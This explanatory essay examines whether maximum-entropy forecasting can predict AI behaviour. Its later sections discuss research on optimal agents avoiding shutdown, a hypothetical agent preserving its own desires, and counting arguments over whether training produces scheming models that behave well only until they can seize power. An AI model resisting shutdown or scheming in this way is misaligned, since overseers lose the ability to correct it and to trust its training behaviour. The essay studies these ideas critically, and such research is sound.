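# Maximum-entropy forecasts of AI behaviour, and why they fail for systems that search

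## Maximum entropy and the idea of a typical state

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assigning probabilities when the known facts leave many possibilities open. A forecaster lists the possibilities, treats the facts as constraints, and picks the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, that satisfies them. The rule grew out of the physics of gases, where it works extremely well, and ecologists and statisticians have since borrowed it. A maximum-entropy forecast of an artificial intelligence (AI) system applies the rule to a list of what the system can do and what limits it, in order to predict what the system will do. How far to trust such a forecast depends on why the rule works for gases, which physicists and philosophers still disagree about.

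### Counting coin tosses

Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced this measure of spread in 1948, for engineers who send messages over noisy channels. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. For a given number of possibilities, entropy is highest when all of them are equally probable.

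Entropy is also a way of counting. A fair coin tossed 100 times can produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of heads and tails, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, all equally probable. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 10²⁹ have exactly 50, and more than 96% have 40 to 60. Someone who knows only that the coin is fair can therefore confidently forecast that about half the tosses will be heads, but cannot usefully predict which sequence will come up.

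The more times a fair coin is tossed, the closer the share of heads is likely to be to half. Corominas-Murtra, Hanel and Jizba (2024), in *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics*, show this with a standard bound. In N tosses, the chance that the share of heads exceeds its expected value by δ or more is at most e^(−2δ²N). For an excess of five percentage points, the bound is less than 1% at 1,000 tosses and about 2 in 10²² at 10,000.

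Entropy gives the number of sequences with a given share of heads, which is roughly 2^(NH) for N tosses, where H is the entropy in bits of a coin with that bias. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits, so 1,000 tosses will almost certainly produce one of about 2⁸⁸¹ sequences with close to 700 heads, a minute fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. Those sequences are typical. In general, a typical state resembles the great majority of the states that satisfy the constraints. It need not be the most probable state. For this coin, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which is still too unlikely for anyone ever to see.

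### From a gas's energy to its pressure

Physicists counted this way long before Shannon. The microstate of a gas is the exact position and momentum of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule. Its macrostate is what instruments can measure, such as volume, temperature and pressure. Many microstates share a macrostate. For example, swapping two identical molecules changes none of the measurements. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how many arrangements of the molecules fit each distribution over positions and speeds. He identified equilibrium, the condition in which a gas settles, with the distribution that has the most arrangements. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the volume its microstates occupy in the space of all possible microstates.

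Energy is enough to predict the pressure of a gas in a given volume because almost all the microstates with that energy produce nearly the same pressure. The pressure on a wall comes from the molecules that bounce off it. Suppose a litre of helium has atoms with a total kinetic energy of 152 joules. In some of the microstates with that energy, every atom flies parallel to the end walls and exerts no pressure on them. In others, all the atoms crowd into one corner. In almost all the rest, the atoms are spread evenly and their motion is shared equally among the three directions of space, so the pressure is two-thirds of the energy divided by the volume, or about one atmosphere. For a gas of given energy, *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* puts the share of exceptions at of order 10 to the power −10²⁰, a decimal with about a hundred billion billion zeros before its first nonzero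 digit.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) lists several gaps in the counting argument. Boltzmann assumed that the molecules do not interact, which is a fair approximation for a thin gas but a bad one for a liquid. The mathematics shows that equilibrium is the largest macrostate, but not that it is always larger than all the others together. Boltzmann's definition would also pick out the same equilibrium for a gas whose molecules never moved. For the count to predict anything, the molecules have to move in a way that takes the gas from rare microstates to common ones.

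J. Willard Gibbs made the calculation easier by fixing the average energy instead of the exact energy and maximising −Σ p log p over the microstates. This gives a microstate with energy E a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β falls as the temperature rises. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a statistician's online notebook, gives the physical reason for the exponential. When a small system takes energy from large surroundings, the number of microstates left to the surroundings shrinks exponentially with the energy taken. The probabilities therefore still come from counting microstates, but now those of the surroundings.

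### What Jaynes changed in 1957

Gibbs's formula for entropy and Shannon's are the same, apart from a constant. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts how Edwin Jaynes, then a graduate student working on statistical mechanics, was stunned by Shannon's work when he came across it in the Princeton library. In 1957 Jaynes proposed that the formulas match because the probabilities in Gibbs's formula describe what a physicist knows about the gas. On this account, the physicist should use the distribution with the highest entropy solely because it assumes nothing beyond the measurements.

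Jaynes turned Boltzmann and Gibbs's claim about physical systems into a rule of inference that can apply to any subject about which someone has incomplete information. A gas is one such subject, and its energy is one piece of data about it. This also changed what counts as failure, because Jaynes held that the maximum-entropy answer is the best estimate the information allows, even if experiment contradicts it.

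Maximum entropy is a rule for cautious guessing, yet it can predict the temperature of a pot of water. *Inferential Scattering* (Jaynes, 1993) explains why, using the example of about a quart of water heated from 20 °C to boiling for morning coffee. In principle, a physicist could follow every molecule of water, pot and burner through the heating and arrive at a certain number of possible final microstates. The maximum-entropy calculation uses only the amount of heat supplied and leaves e^(6.5 × 10²⁵) times as many microstates possible, but both calculations give the same final energy. The pot's exact position, the number of molecules it holds and the burner's current all vary slightly from morning to morning. A result that is the same every morning therefore can't depend on these details, only on the heat supplied, which is the same each time.

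This argument works because nothing else that affects the result repeats. If a device let the fastest molecules escape each time, for example, the heat supplied would no longer be enough to predict the temperature.

### Two readings of the method's success

There are two accounts of why the maximum-entropy method works. Jaynes held that it is sound reasoning from partial information. The other account is that it is a shortcut for counting states, and that it gives the right answer only when some process samples the states with equal probability.

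Both accounts lead to the same formulas, so the formulas do not settle the matter. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) compares a physical system in equilibrium, which maximises entropy because it spends most of its time in the largest macrostate, with a statistician, who maximises entropy to get the least informative distribution that fits the constraints. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the link between the two ideas as a coincidence of mathematical form. Its physical derivation relies on the conservation of energy, the behaviour of very large numbers of particles, and the ergodic hypothesis, which holds that over a long time a system visits each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size.

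*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* justifies maximising entropy as a shortcut for repeated sampling. Among very large samples drawn from a uniform distribution, those whose averages match the constraints look like the maximum-entropy distribution with overwhelming probability. The formula spares the forecaster from drawing and discarding samples, but the argument assumes the uniform distribution, and no logic of inference supplies that assumption. Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026), in *Grand-Canonical Typicality*, make a similar argument about quantum systems. They regard entropy maximisation as an unsatisfactory justification for the standard formulas. In their view, the formulas are justified because a small system looks the way they predict in most of the possible joint states of the system and its surroundings, and because thermal equilibrium behaves like most states.

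Critics of Jaynes object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that kettles boil because of what their molecules do, regardless of what anyone knows about them. Jaynes's followers reply that a failed forecast is useful because it reveals a constraint the forecaster left out. The counting account also has a weakness, since its condition is hard to establish even in physics, where many systems that obey the formulas, including the ideal gas, are not ergodic. Still, the counting account seems the better guide for someone who wants forecasts that come true, not just defensible ones, because it gives the forecaster something to check.

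The difference between the two readings matters most when someone has chosen the state for a purpose. Suppose a player can arrange 100 coins on a table however they like and earns a pound for every head. A forecaster who knows only that there are 100 two-sided coins will put a probability of more than 96% on 40 to 60 heads, but the player will lay all 100 heads up. On Jaynes's reading, the forecaster reasoned correctly from incomplete facts and should now add the payment to them. On the counting reading, the forecast never had any bearing on that table, because nobody tossed the coins and the number of arrangements with about 50 heads didn't affect the player's choice. Once the forecaster knows about the payment, the two readings lead to much the same forecast. Before then, Jaynes's reading allows the forecaster to state the 96%, while the counting reading requires the forecaster to find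 out first how the coins came to be arranged.

A gas can be in the same situation as the player. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon operating a shutter between a hot gas and a cold one, letting only fast molecules through to the hot side. The total energy and the possible microstates stay the same, but the temperatures move further apart instead of evening out. Physicists have argued ever since over whether such a demon could work without increasing entropy elsewhere. An ordinary refrigerator gets a similar result by using electricity.

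Preference can also vary in strength. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues take any biased coin, raise the probability of each face to a power β and rescale, so that β works like an inverse temperature. If the coin starts at 70% heads, it becomes fair at β = 0 and lands heads 98.6% of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the only typical sequence left is all heads, which the paid player always produces even though the unaltered coin never does.

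### A trained AI system

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. In deployment, when people use the model, its weights usually stay fixed while it answers questions, operates other software or works through a long task by itself.

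A system's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions in each situation. A language model's policy is, in effect, its next-word probabilities. Forecasting a system means forecasting what its policy will produce.

Coins made one thing easy that is hard for language models. It was natural to count every sequence of tosses equally, but if a forecaster counts every string of letters equally, nearly all the strings are gibberish, and so is the forecast. The forecaster therefore needs a reference distribution, the weights given to the possibilities before any constraint applies. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference R:

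D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / R(x)]

Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a relative entropy of 0.53 bits to a fair one. Given a reference distribution, the maximum-entropy forecast is the distribution with the lowest relative entropy to the reference among those that satisfy the constraints, and which states count as typical depends on the reference's weights. If the reference gives all possibilities equal weight, this is the same as choosing the distribution with the highest entropy.

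The player with the coins is an optimiser, a process that searches, which means it compares possibilities by a score and favours those that score high. Reinforcement learning is an optimiser that works on a model's weights. The model it produces may also be an optimiser, for instance when it drafts several plans and carries out the one it rates best. Optimisers often push up a proxy score, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. For example, developers may want working software while the training rewards programs that pass a set of tests.

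A model that has only been pretrained, and that samples each word from its learned probabilities, is somewhat like the tossed coin, although an optimiser also set those probabilities. A model that compares many possible actions to get a good score is closer to the paid player. Current systems have usually had both kinds of training, and nobody can tell from a list of constraints which kind of behaviour a given task will bring out. This leaves open when knowing the limits on an AI system tells us what it will usually do.

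## Choosing the set of possibilities and the starting weights

Before looking at any constraint, a forecaster has to choose the set of possibilities and a starting weight for each. The maximum-entropy rule takes both choices as given, and either one can change the forecast.

Suppose a customer-service system replies to each complaint with zero, one or two messages, and sends one on average. The highest-entropy distribution with that average gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third. If we split the single message into formal and informal, there are four possibilities, and the highest-entropy distribution with the same average gives each a probability of one quarter. The probability of a single message rises from one third to one half, although we have learned nothing new about how many messages the system sends.

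The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave a general proof in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) that the maximum-entropy probability of an event can depend on the choice of algebra (the collection of events that receive probabilities), even when the constraints hold in every algebra considered. Maximum entropy therefore inherits an old problem from the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them.

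A reference distribution removes the contradiction. When the colleague splits the single message into two possibilities, the forecaster can split its weight of a third into two sixths, and minimising relative entropy then gives a total of a third again. But this rule doesn't determine whether a third or a half was the right starting weight, which depends on the system. If the system first decides how many messages to send and then picks a style, a third is the natural starting weight. If it draws at random from four stored responses, two of which are single messages, the right weight is a half.

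### When symmetry settles the weights

The problem is worse for continuous quantities. In an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes of unknown size. If every side length up to 2 cm is equally probable, half the cubes have sides under 1 cm. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally probable, only an eighth do.

Jaynes accepted that maximum entropy needs a reference distribution here, which he called the invariant measure, and that the entropy rule can't supply it. He tried to derive it from symmetry. If two people describe the same problem in different terms, and neither knows anything the other doesn't, they should assign the same probabilities. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes applied this to Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century puzzle, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle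 inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which quantity the solver treats as uniformly distributed. Jaynes imagined someone throwing straws at a circle on the floor. The puzzle doesn't give the circle's exact position or size, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle moves slightly or grows. Only one distribution of chords meets that condition, and it gives 1/2. Jaynes also threw real straws, and the results agreed with this distribution.

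This works when the process that produces the outcomes has the symmetry, and when the symmetry connects every possibility with every other. A thrown die meets both conditions for its six faces, but not for its orientation in space. Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that dice almost never come to rest on a corner, and that they land evenly on their faces only because manufacturers build them to.

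Neural networks, including language models, have exact symmetries too. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, so this symmetry doesn't help a forecaster weigh one behaviour against another. To do that, the forecaster needs evidence about how the system came about.

### Starting weights for a language model

Weighting all strings of text equally is the least informed option, and it predicts gibberish. Equal weights make more sense for a system with few possible actions, such as pressing the buttons of a video game, and some training methods favour them. Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus amounts to starting from a uniform distribution over actions and treating the reward as evidence about which actions to take.

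Even with a short list of possibilities, the forecaster has to choose whether to count moves or results. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) observe in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination.

A pretrained model's outputs are a much better starting point for text. The model already gives gibberish a tiny probability, and the forecaster can sample from it in the situation of interest. Developers often use the pretrained model as a reference too. Many add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows with the relative entropy between the new policy and the old one. Belrose and Pope explain that this makes the old policy act like a prior belief, which the reward then updates. But a pretrained model may almost never do what the finished system does routinely. If the pretrained model completes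 a long programming task once in 10,000 attempts, a forecast that starts from it will predict failure until some constraint, such as a measured success rate, corrects the forecast.

Logs of an earlier version of the system have less of that weakness, because they reflect fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, real users and real tools. But if a behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Giving it a reference weight of zero would be a serious mistake, because relative entropy is infinite when a forecast gives any probability to something with zero weight. The behaviour's probability would then stay at zero under any constraint that other possibilities can satisfy. A forecaster can avoid this by mixing in a small share of a broader distribution, for instance 99% logs and 1% pretrained model. Logs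 also can't show what a more capable successor will be able to do.

A forecaster can also count settings of the network's weights. This means drawing weights at random, keeping the settings that fit the training data, and observing how the resulting networks behave. Behaviours that occupy more volume in the space of weights get more probability. An advantage of this method is that it counts the things training adjusts. As with the cubes, however, the volumes depend on the choice of measurement, here whether the weights are recorded directly or as logarithms. Researchers usually settle this by using the random distribution from which training starts. Training also doesn't draw weights at random, so experiments are needed to tell whether the volumes predict its results. The forecast also describes models trained on certain data in general, so it is less useful to someone who can sample from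 the particular model in question.

For a language model that already exists, the pretrained model and the logs are the natural sources of starting weights. A forecaster who has both can run the forecast from each and compare the results to see how much depends on that choice. Neither is available for a system that nobody has built yet, and much of the debate about advanced AI concerns such systems. Writers on the subject have often started from ignorance about what the system will want.

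### One outcome against nine

Ignorance about goals can give a very different forecast from ignorance about actions. For example, an agent might have two possible moves, where the first leads to a single final outcome and the second lets the agent choose among nine others. A forecaster who has no reason to expect one move over the other gives each 50%.

Another forecaster doesn't know the agent's utilities, the numbers that describe how much it likes each outcome. They treat the ten utilities as independent draws from the same continuous distribution and assume that the agent pursues the outcome it likes most. Each outcome then has a 10% chance of being that one, and nine of the ten require the second move, so the forecaster gives the second move a 90% probability.

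The second forecaster has assumed a good deal, although both can say that they assumed nothing. If the nine outcomes differ only in details that don't matter to the agent, they all have the same utility and the probability of the second move goes back to 50%. If the agent can't choose among the nine and gets one of them by chance, it compares one utility with the average of nine others. The probability is then also 50% if the utilities are drawn from a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve. The forecast also changes if the second move has a drawback. Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and making the second move reduces the agent's utility by c. The probability of the first move is then c + (1 − c¹⁰)/10. A reduction of 0.25 lowers the probability of the second move to 65%, and a reduction of 0.4 makes the two moves equally probable.

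The 90% also isn't a frequency for any one agent. An agent with fixed utilities will make the same move every time it faces this choice. A gas passes through its typical states as its molecules move, but here the variety exists only across the agents that the forecaster has imagined.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each action gives known probabilities for the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

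POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In the example with ten outcomes, the first move would lead to a state with a power of 1/2, and the second to a state with a power of 9/10.

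Turner and colleagues call this the maximum-entropy distribution over rewards, but their main results don't depend on it. If a reward function makes the single outcome the best, swapping its reward with that of any of the nine others makes the second move optimal. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to ten outcomes, and the single outcome gets the highest reward in exactly a tenth of them. Turner and colleagues prove that the same kind of imbalance occurs wherever one set of options contains a copy of another plus additional options. Shutdown is the most important case. A switched-off agent stays in one final state, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown if it can.

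Real systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that they still tend towards the larger set of outcomes if their choices are retargetable, meaning that a change in some setting, such as the reward, can redirect them from the smaller set to the larger one. If each setting that favours the smaller set has n different rearrangements that favour the larger one, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. Even an agent that picks a final outcome at random, whatever its rewards, shows this tendency, though an agent that always makes the same move doesn't.

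Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so changing the reward can't make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room if swords are worth more than keys. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable and so produce agents that seek power more often.

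The same game shows how much the forecast depends on what the forecaster counts. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the forecaster assigns rewards to actions, the count is four to one against climbing down. If the forecaster assigns them to what happens later, most reward functions favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more situations. Counting later results seems better for a system trained to achieve results, since its developers vary the desired result when they give it a new task.

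"Most reward functions" means most of the rearrangements, each given equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice. Developers try to write rewards for what they want rather than choosing them at random, although Turner and colleagues suspect that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. A trained system also may not end up pursuing its reward at all. The theorems show that avoiding shutdown serves many purposes, but they don't give the probability that a particular developer will build a system with one of those purposes.

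### Random desires without much convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) reaches a more modest conclusion from a similar starting point. The paper examines Nick Bostrom's claim that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. These random numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it.

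For any single decision between two acts, Gallow proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would bring in resources or keep Sia running. With more than two acts, small differences appear. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with more predictable results, because averaging over many possible results pulls an act's expected value towards the middle. In one example with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.

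Stronger tendencies appear only when Sia makes a sequence of decisions. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With ten prizes and no penalty for waiting, today's prize is the best only one time in ten, so Sia waits 90% of the time, as in the example above. Gallow agrees that random desires favour keeping choices open, but doesn't think this is a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette opens up more plans, so an agent that picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it is much more likely to play.

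Gallow also finds that Sia tends to preserve her own desires. In a simple case, changing them would commit her to one result, while keeping them leaves her free to pick the better of two others. If all three are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times in three. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality in pursuing goals doesn't require an agent to preserve those goals.

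Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues mostly about which decisions real systems will face. Turner and colleagues' theorems apply best to decisions where one option closes off nearly everything, as shutdown does. Gallow's even odds apply to isolated choices, and he also allows that an agent may care how it reaches a result. For instance, an agent that wants only to calculate digits of π may not want to stop calculating to gather resources. The theorems seem more relevant to a system that carries out long tasks and can plan around an interruption. But the strength of the tendency to keep options open then depends on what the system must give up to do so and how many real alternatives it has. We can't infer either from the assumption that desires are random.

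### Counting schemers

The most disputed count of this kind concerns scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word for a model that aims for high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. The worry is that such a model would look well behaved until it had a chance to carry out its plan.

According to the counting argument, a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, for example, its goal has to be gold coins, or something that nearly always goes with them. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because each of these goals gives it the same reason to perform well for now. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-reward models and, other things being equal, we should expect training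 to produce one.

Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this strict version, since training may favour one kind of model over the other regardless of how many there are of each. He compares it to guessing whether Bob had Chinese or Mexican food for dinner in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But Bob may have chosen the cuisine first, and counting cuisines gives 50%. A forecaster who finds the two ways of counting equally plausible could average the results and say about 70%. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without some reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He describes this argument as "not especially principled" but still finds it persuasive, and he puts the probability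 of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed models.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. An astronomical number of functions give the right answer on all 992, and nearly all of them are wrong almost everywhere else. A forecaster who counted functions would expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new problems, yet trained networks do learn to add. Training can also produce bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and many of these had weights close to those of networks that worked well. Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments rest on the principle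 of indifference, which they consider unsound.

One reply in the comments below the essay is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, so counting settings predicts that networks will learn to add. On this view, counting works if the possibilities are weighted sensibly, and the question is whether sensible weights favour schemers. One commenter thinks they do, because a design that leaves the goal open is simpler to specify than one that spells out a particular goal such as helpfulness. Another objects that the number of possible goals no longer matters once simplicity sets the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 60%.

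The same commenter cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin was always at the far right of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to fix this, although many stranger goals would also have fitted those levels. This is evidence against the idea that training picks at random among the goals that fit. It is weaker evidence about whether training produces schemers, because an agent that understood its training and wanted something else would also have fetched the coin.

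Belrose and Pope also have an argument for readers who still find indifference reasonable in some cases. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to whatever explains everything else in a problem. Belrose and Pope argue that an AI system's goals don't have that role. In their view, a model learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people then describe some of those habits as goals. A forecaster who agrees should start from the behaviour in the training data, which in practice means something like the pretrained model. This is a good reason to start there for current language models in familiar situations, but a weaker one for a future system that makes explicit long-term plans, which is the kind of system Carlsmith assumes in his argument.

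The objection defeats the strict argument, because nobody has given a reason to weight all goals equally and networks clearly don't weight all functions equally. The hazy argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't produce a probability. Refuting a counting argument also doesn't show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but they base this on separate claims about training. One, for example, is that training favours functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, cites their essay and revisits the question. More evidence about what training favours would do more to settle the question than a longer list of goals. The most direct way to get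 that evidence is to train many models by the same method and see how often each kind of goal appears, but a successful schemer would look like a model with the intended goal.

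## Listing the constraints and checking which ones bind

After choosing the starting weights, a forecaster has to turn facts about the particular system into constraints. Some facts are easy to convert. If the software that delivers a customer-service system's replies blocks any third message, the forecaster assigns zero probability to every possibility with three or more messages. A measured average is harder to convert because it describes complaints the system has already answered, while the forecast is about complaints it hasn't seen.

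### From an observed average to an expected value

Forecasters usually set the expected value equal to the observed average. Suppose a system can send zero, one or two messages per complaint, and averaged 1.5 last month. With equal starting weights and that mean, the maximum-entropy forecast gives a probability of 11.6% to no messages, 26.8% to one and 61.6% to two.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this step a constraint rule and points out that other available rules lead to very different probabilities. Uffink also finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory. According to *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, nothing in logic or probability theory motivates the rule, and it seems plausible only because people are used to single-peaked distributions, where the average is close to the most common value.

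Suppose an AI agent completes all 100 of its daily tasks on half the days and none on the others, because its login sometimes expires overnight. It averages 50 tasks a day. If every number from 0 to 100 has the same starting weight, the maximum-entropy forecast with that mean gives each number about 1%, so the only two results that occur get about 2% between them. The notebook describes a similar problem in models of random networks, where the expected value often falls between two peaks and is very improbable.

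It is also unclear which average to use. In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) notes that anyone who has the individual results can also average their squares, their cubes or any other function of them. Constraining all of these together reproduces the observed frequencies. A forecaster who constrains only the mean assumes that the rest of the data doesn't matter for the prediction.

Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, works out when the usual rule is a good approximation. The paper starts from a Bayesian model in which the order of the observations doesn't matter and the forecaster has prior beliefs about the long-run frequencies. The exact prediction depends on the number of observations, N, and on L, which measures how strongly the prior favours frequencies close to the reference distribution. If L is large and N is much larger still, the prediction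 approaches the maximum-entropy distribution whose mean equals the observed average. If L is much larger than N, the data have little effect and the prediction stays close to the reference distribution.

The approximation also needs many more observations than possible outcomes. The 20,000 throws in Rudolf Wolf's nineteenth-century dice records are plenty for a six-sided die. But a language model has more possible replies than anyone could test, so a forecaster has to sort them into a few categories first, such as success, failure and refusal.

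Small samples are a problem even when there are only two outcomes. If a model succeeds at a task 20 times out of 20, the usual rule sets its expected success rate to the sample average, 100%, which gives failure a probability of zero. A Bayesian forecaster who started with a uniform prior over success rates would give failure on the next attempt a probability of 1 in 22. Caticha shows that the best estimate of the expected value differs from the sample average by a correction that depends on the prior and has a factor of 1/n for n observations, so it becomes negligible only in large samples.

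### The conflict with Bayesian conditioning

Bayesian conditioning is the standard way to learn from an event. The forecaster rules out the possibilities that the event contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A probability today must therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. In 1971 the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy conflicts with this requirement.

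The customer-service system shows why. A forecaster who knows nothing about the mean gives a single message a probability of one third. If they learn that the mean is 1.5 or 0.5, the probability falls to 26.8%. Learning the mean lowers the probability unless the mean is exactly 1, which leaves it unchanged. A forecaster who knows this should give a lower probability from the start, unless they are already certain that the mean is 1. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, gives a version from physics, in which a physicist who knows only a system's possible energies has to be certain that its surroundings are infinitely hot.

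Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, denied any inconsistency. They argued that saying the mean is the middle value amounts to saying there is no reason to prefer any value, since both lead to the same distribution. Friedman answered that a measurement that happens to fall in the middle is still positive information, unlike having no measurement. Friedman also considered evidence that places the mean within a range instead of at a point. If the range includes the middle value, maximum entropy again gives the uniform distribution. Otherwise it gives the same answer as a mean at the end of the range nearest the middle, so the conflict remains.

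Caticha gives a better reply by separating four situations that people describe with the same equation. In the best case, the forecaster knows which quantity is relevant and what its expected value is. More commonly in physics, they know which quantity is relevant but not its value. For example, a physicist may know that a gas is in thermal equilibrium without knowing its temperature, and can leave the average energy unspecified until they measure the temperature. A forecaster may also know a quantity's expected value without knowing whether the quantity is relevant. Maximum entropy then gives the best prediction available but doesn't guarantee that it will be good. If the forecaster knows neither, they have no constraint to impose.

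On this account, Friedman and Shimony treated complete ignorance as if it were knowledge of which quantity to constrain. If a forecaster knows that the mean number of messages is the right quantity, it makes sense to average over its possible values, and that knowledge justifies a lower probability for a single message. Without it, the forecaster could just as well number the three possibilities in a different order, and the same calculation would lower the probability of a different one.

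This removes the contradiction, but maximum entropy still can't identify the relevant quantities. For a gas, we know from physics that energy is the relevant quantity. Nobody has a comparable theory of which averages determine a language model's behaviour, so most measured averages of AI systems are only values that someone happens to know.

Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, reconcile the two methods by starting from Bayes' theorem. They consider every candidate distribution q and give it a probability proportional to

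e^(H(q) − C(q)/σ²) × e^(−N·D(p‖q))

The first factor is the prior, where H(q) is the candidate's entropy, C(q) is its average squared departure from the constraint, and σ is a tolerance. A small σ makes the constraint nearly exact, and a very large one makes it irrelevant. The second factor is the likelihood, which measures how well the candidate fits the frequencies p seen in N observations and has more influence as N grows. Maximum entropy is the special case in which the prior concentrates almost entirely on one distribution.

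This approach suits AI systems because it separates limits that software imposes, which belong in the prior, from measured success rates, which belong in the likelihood. A success rate measured on 20 tasks therefore has only the weight of 20 observations.

### Sorting the constraints on a deployed system

Suppose the customer-service system can also pay refunds, and the company that runs it wants to forecast its behaviour. The company's list of constraints will include hard limits, such as the system's permissions, budget and context length (how much text the model can process at once). It will also include the developers' instructions and measured averages, such as the success rate and the refusal rate (the share of requests the system declines).

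For each item, the forecaster should ask who or what enforces it, whether the system can affect it, how it was measured, and whether deployment differs from the test. An enforced constraint is a limit that the system cannot change or avoid. An observed regularity is a pattern that has held so far, though nothing forces the system to keep it. The table applies this to invented figures.

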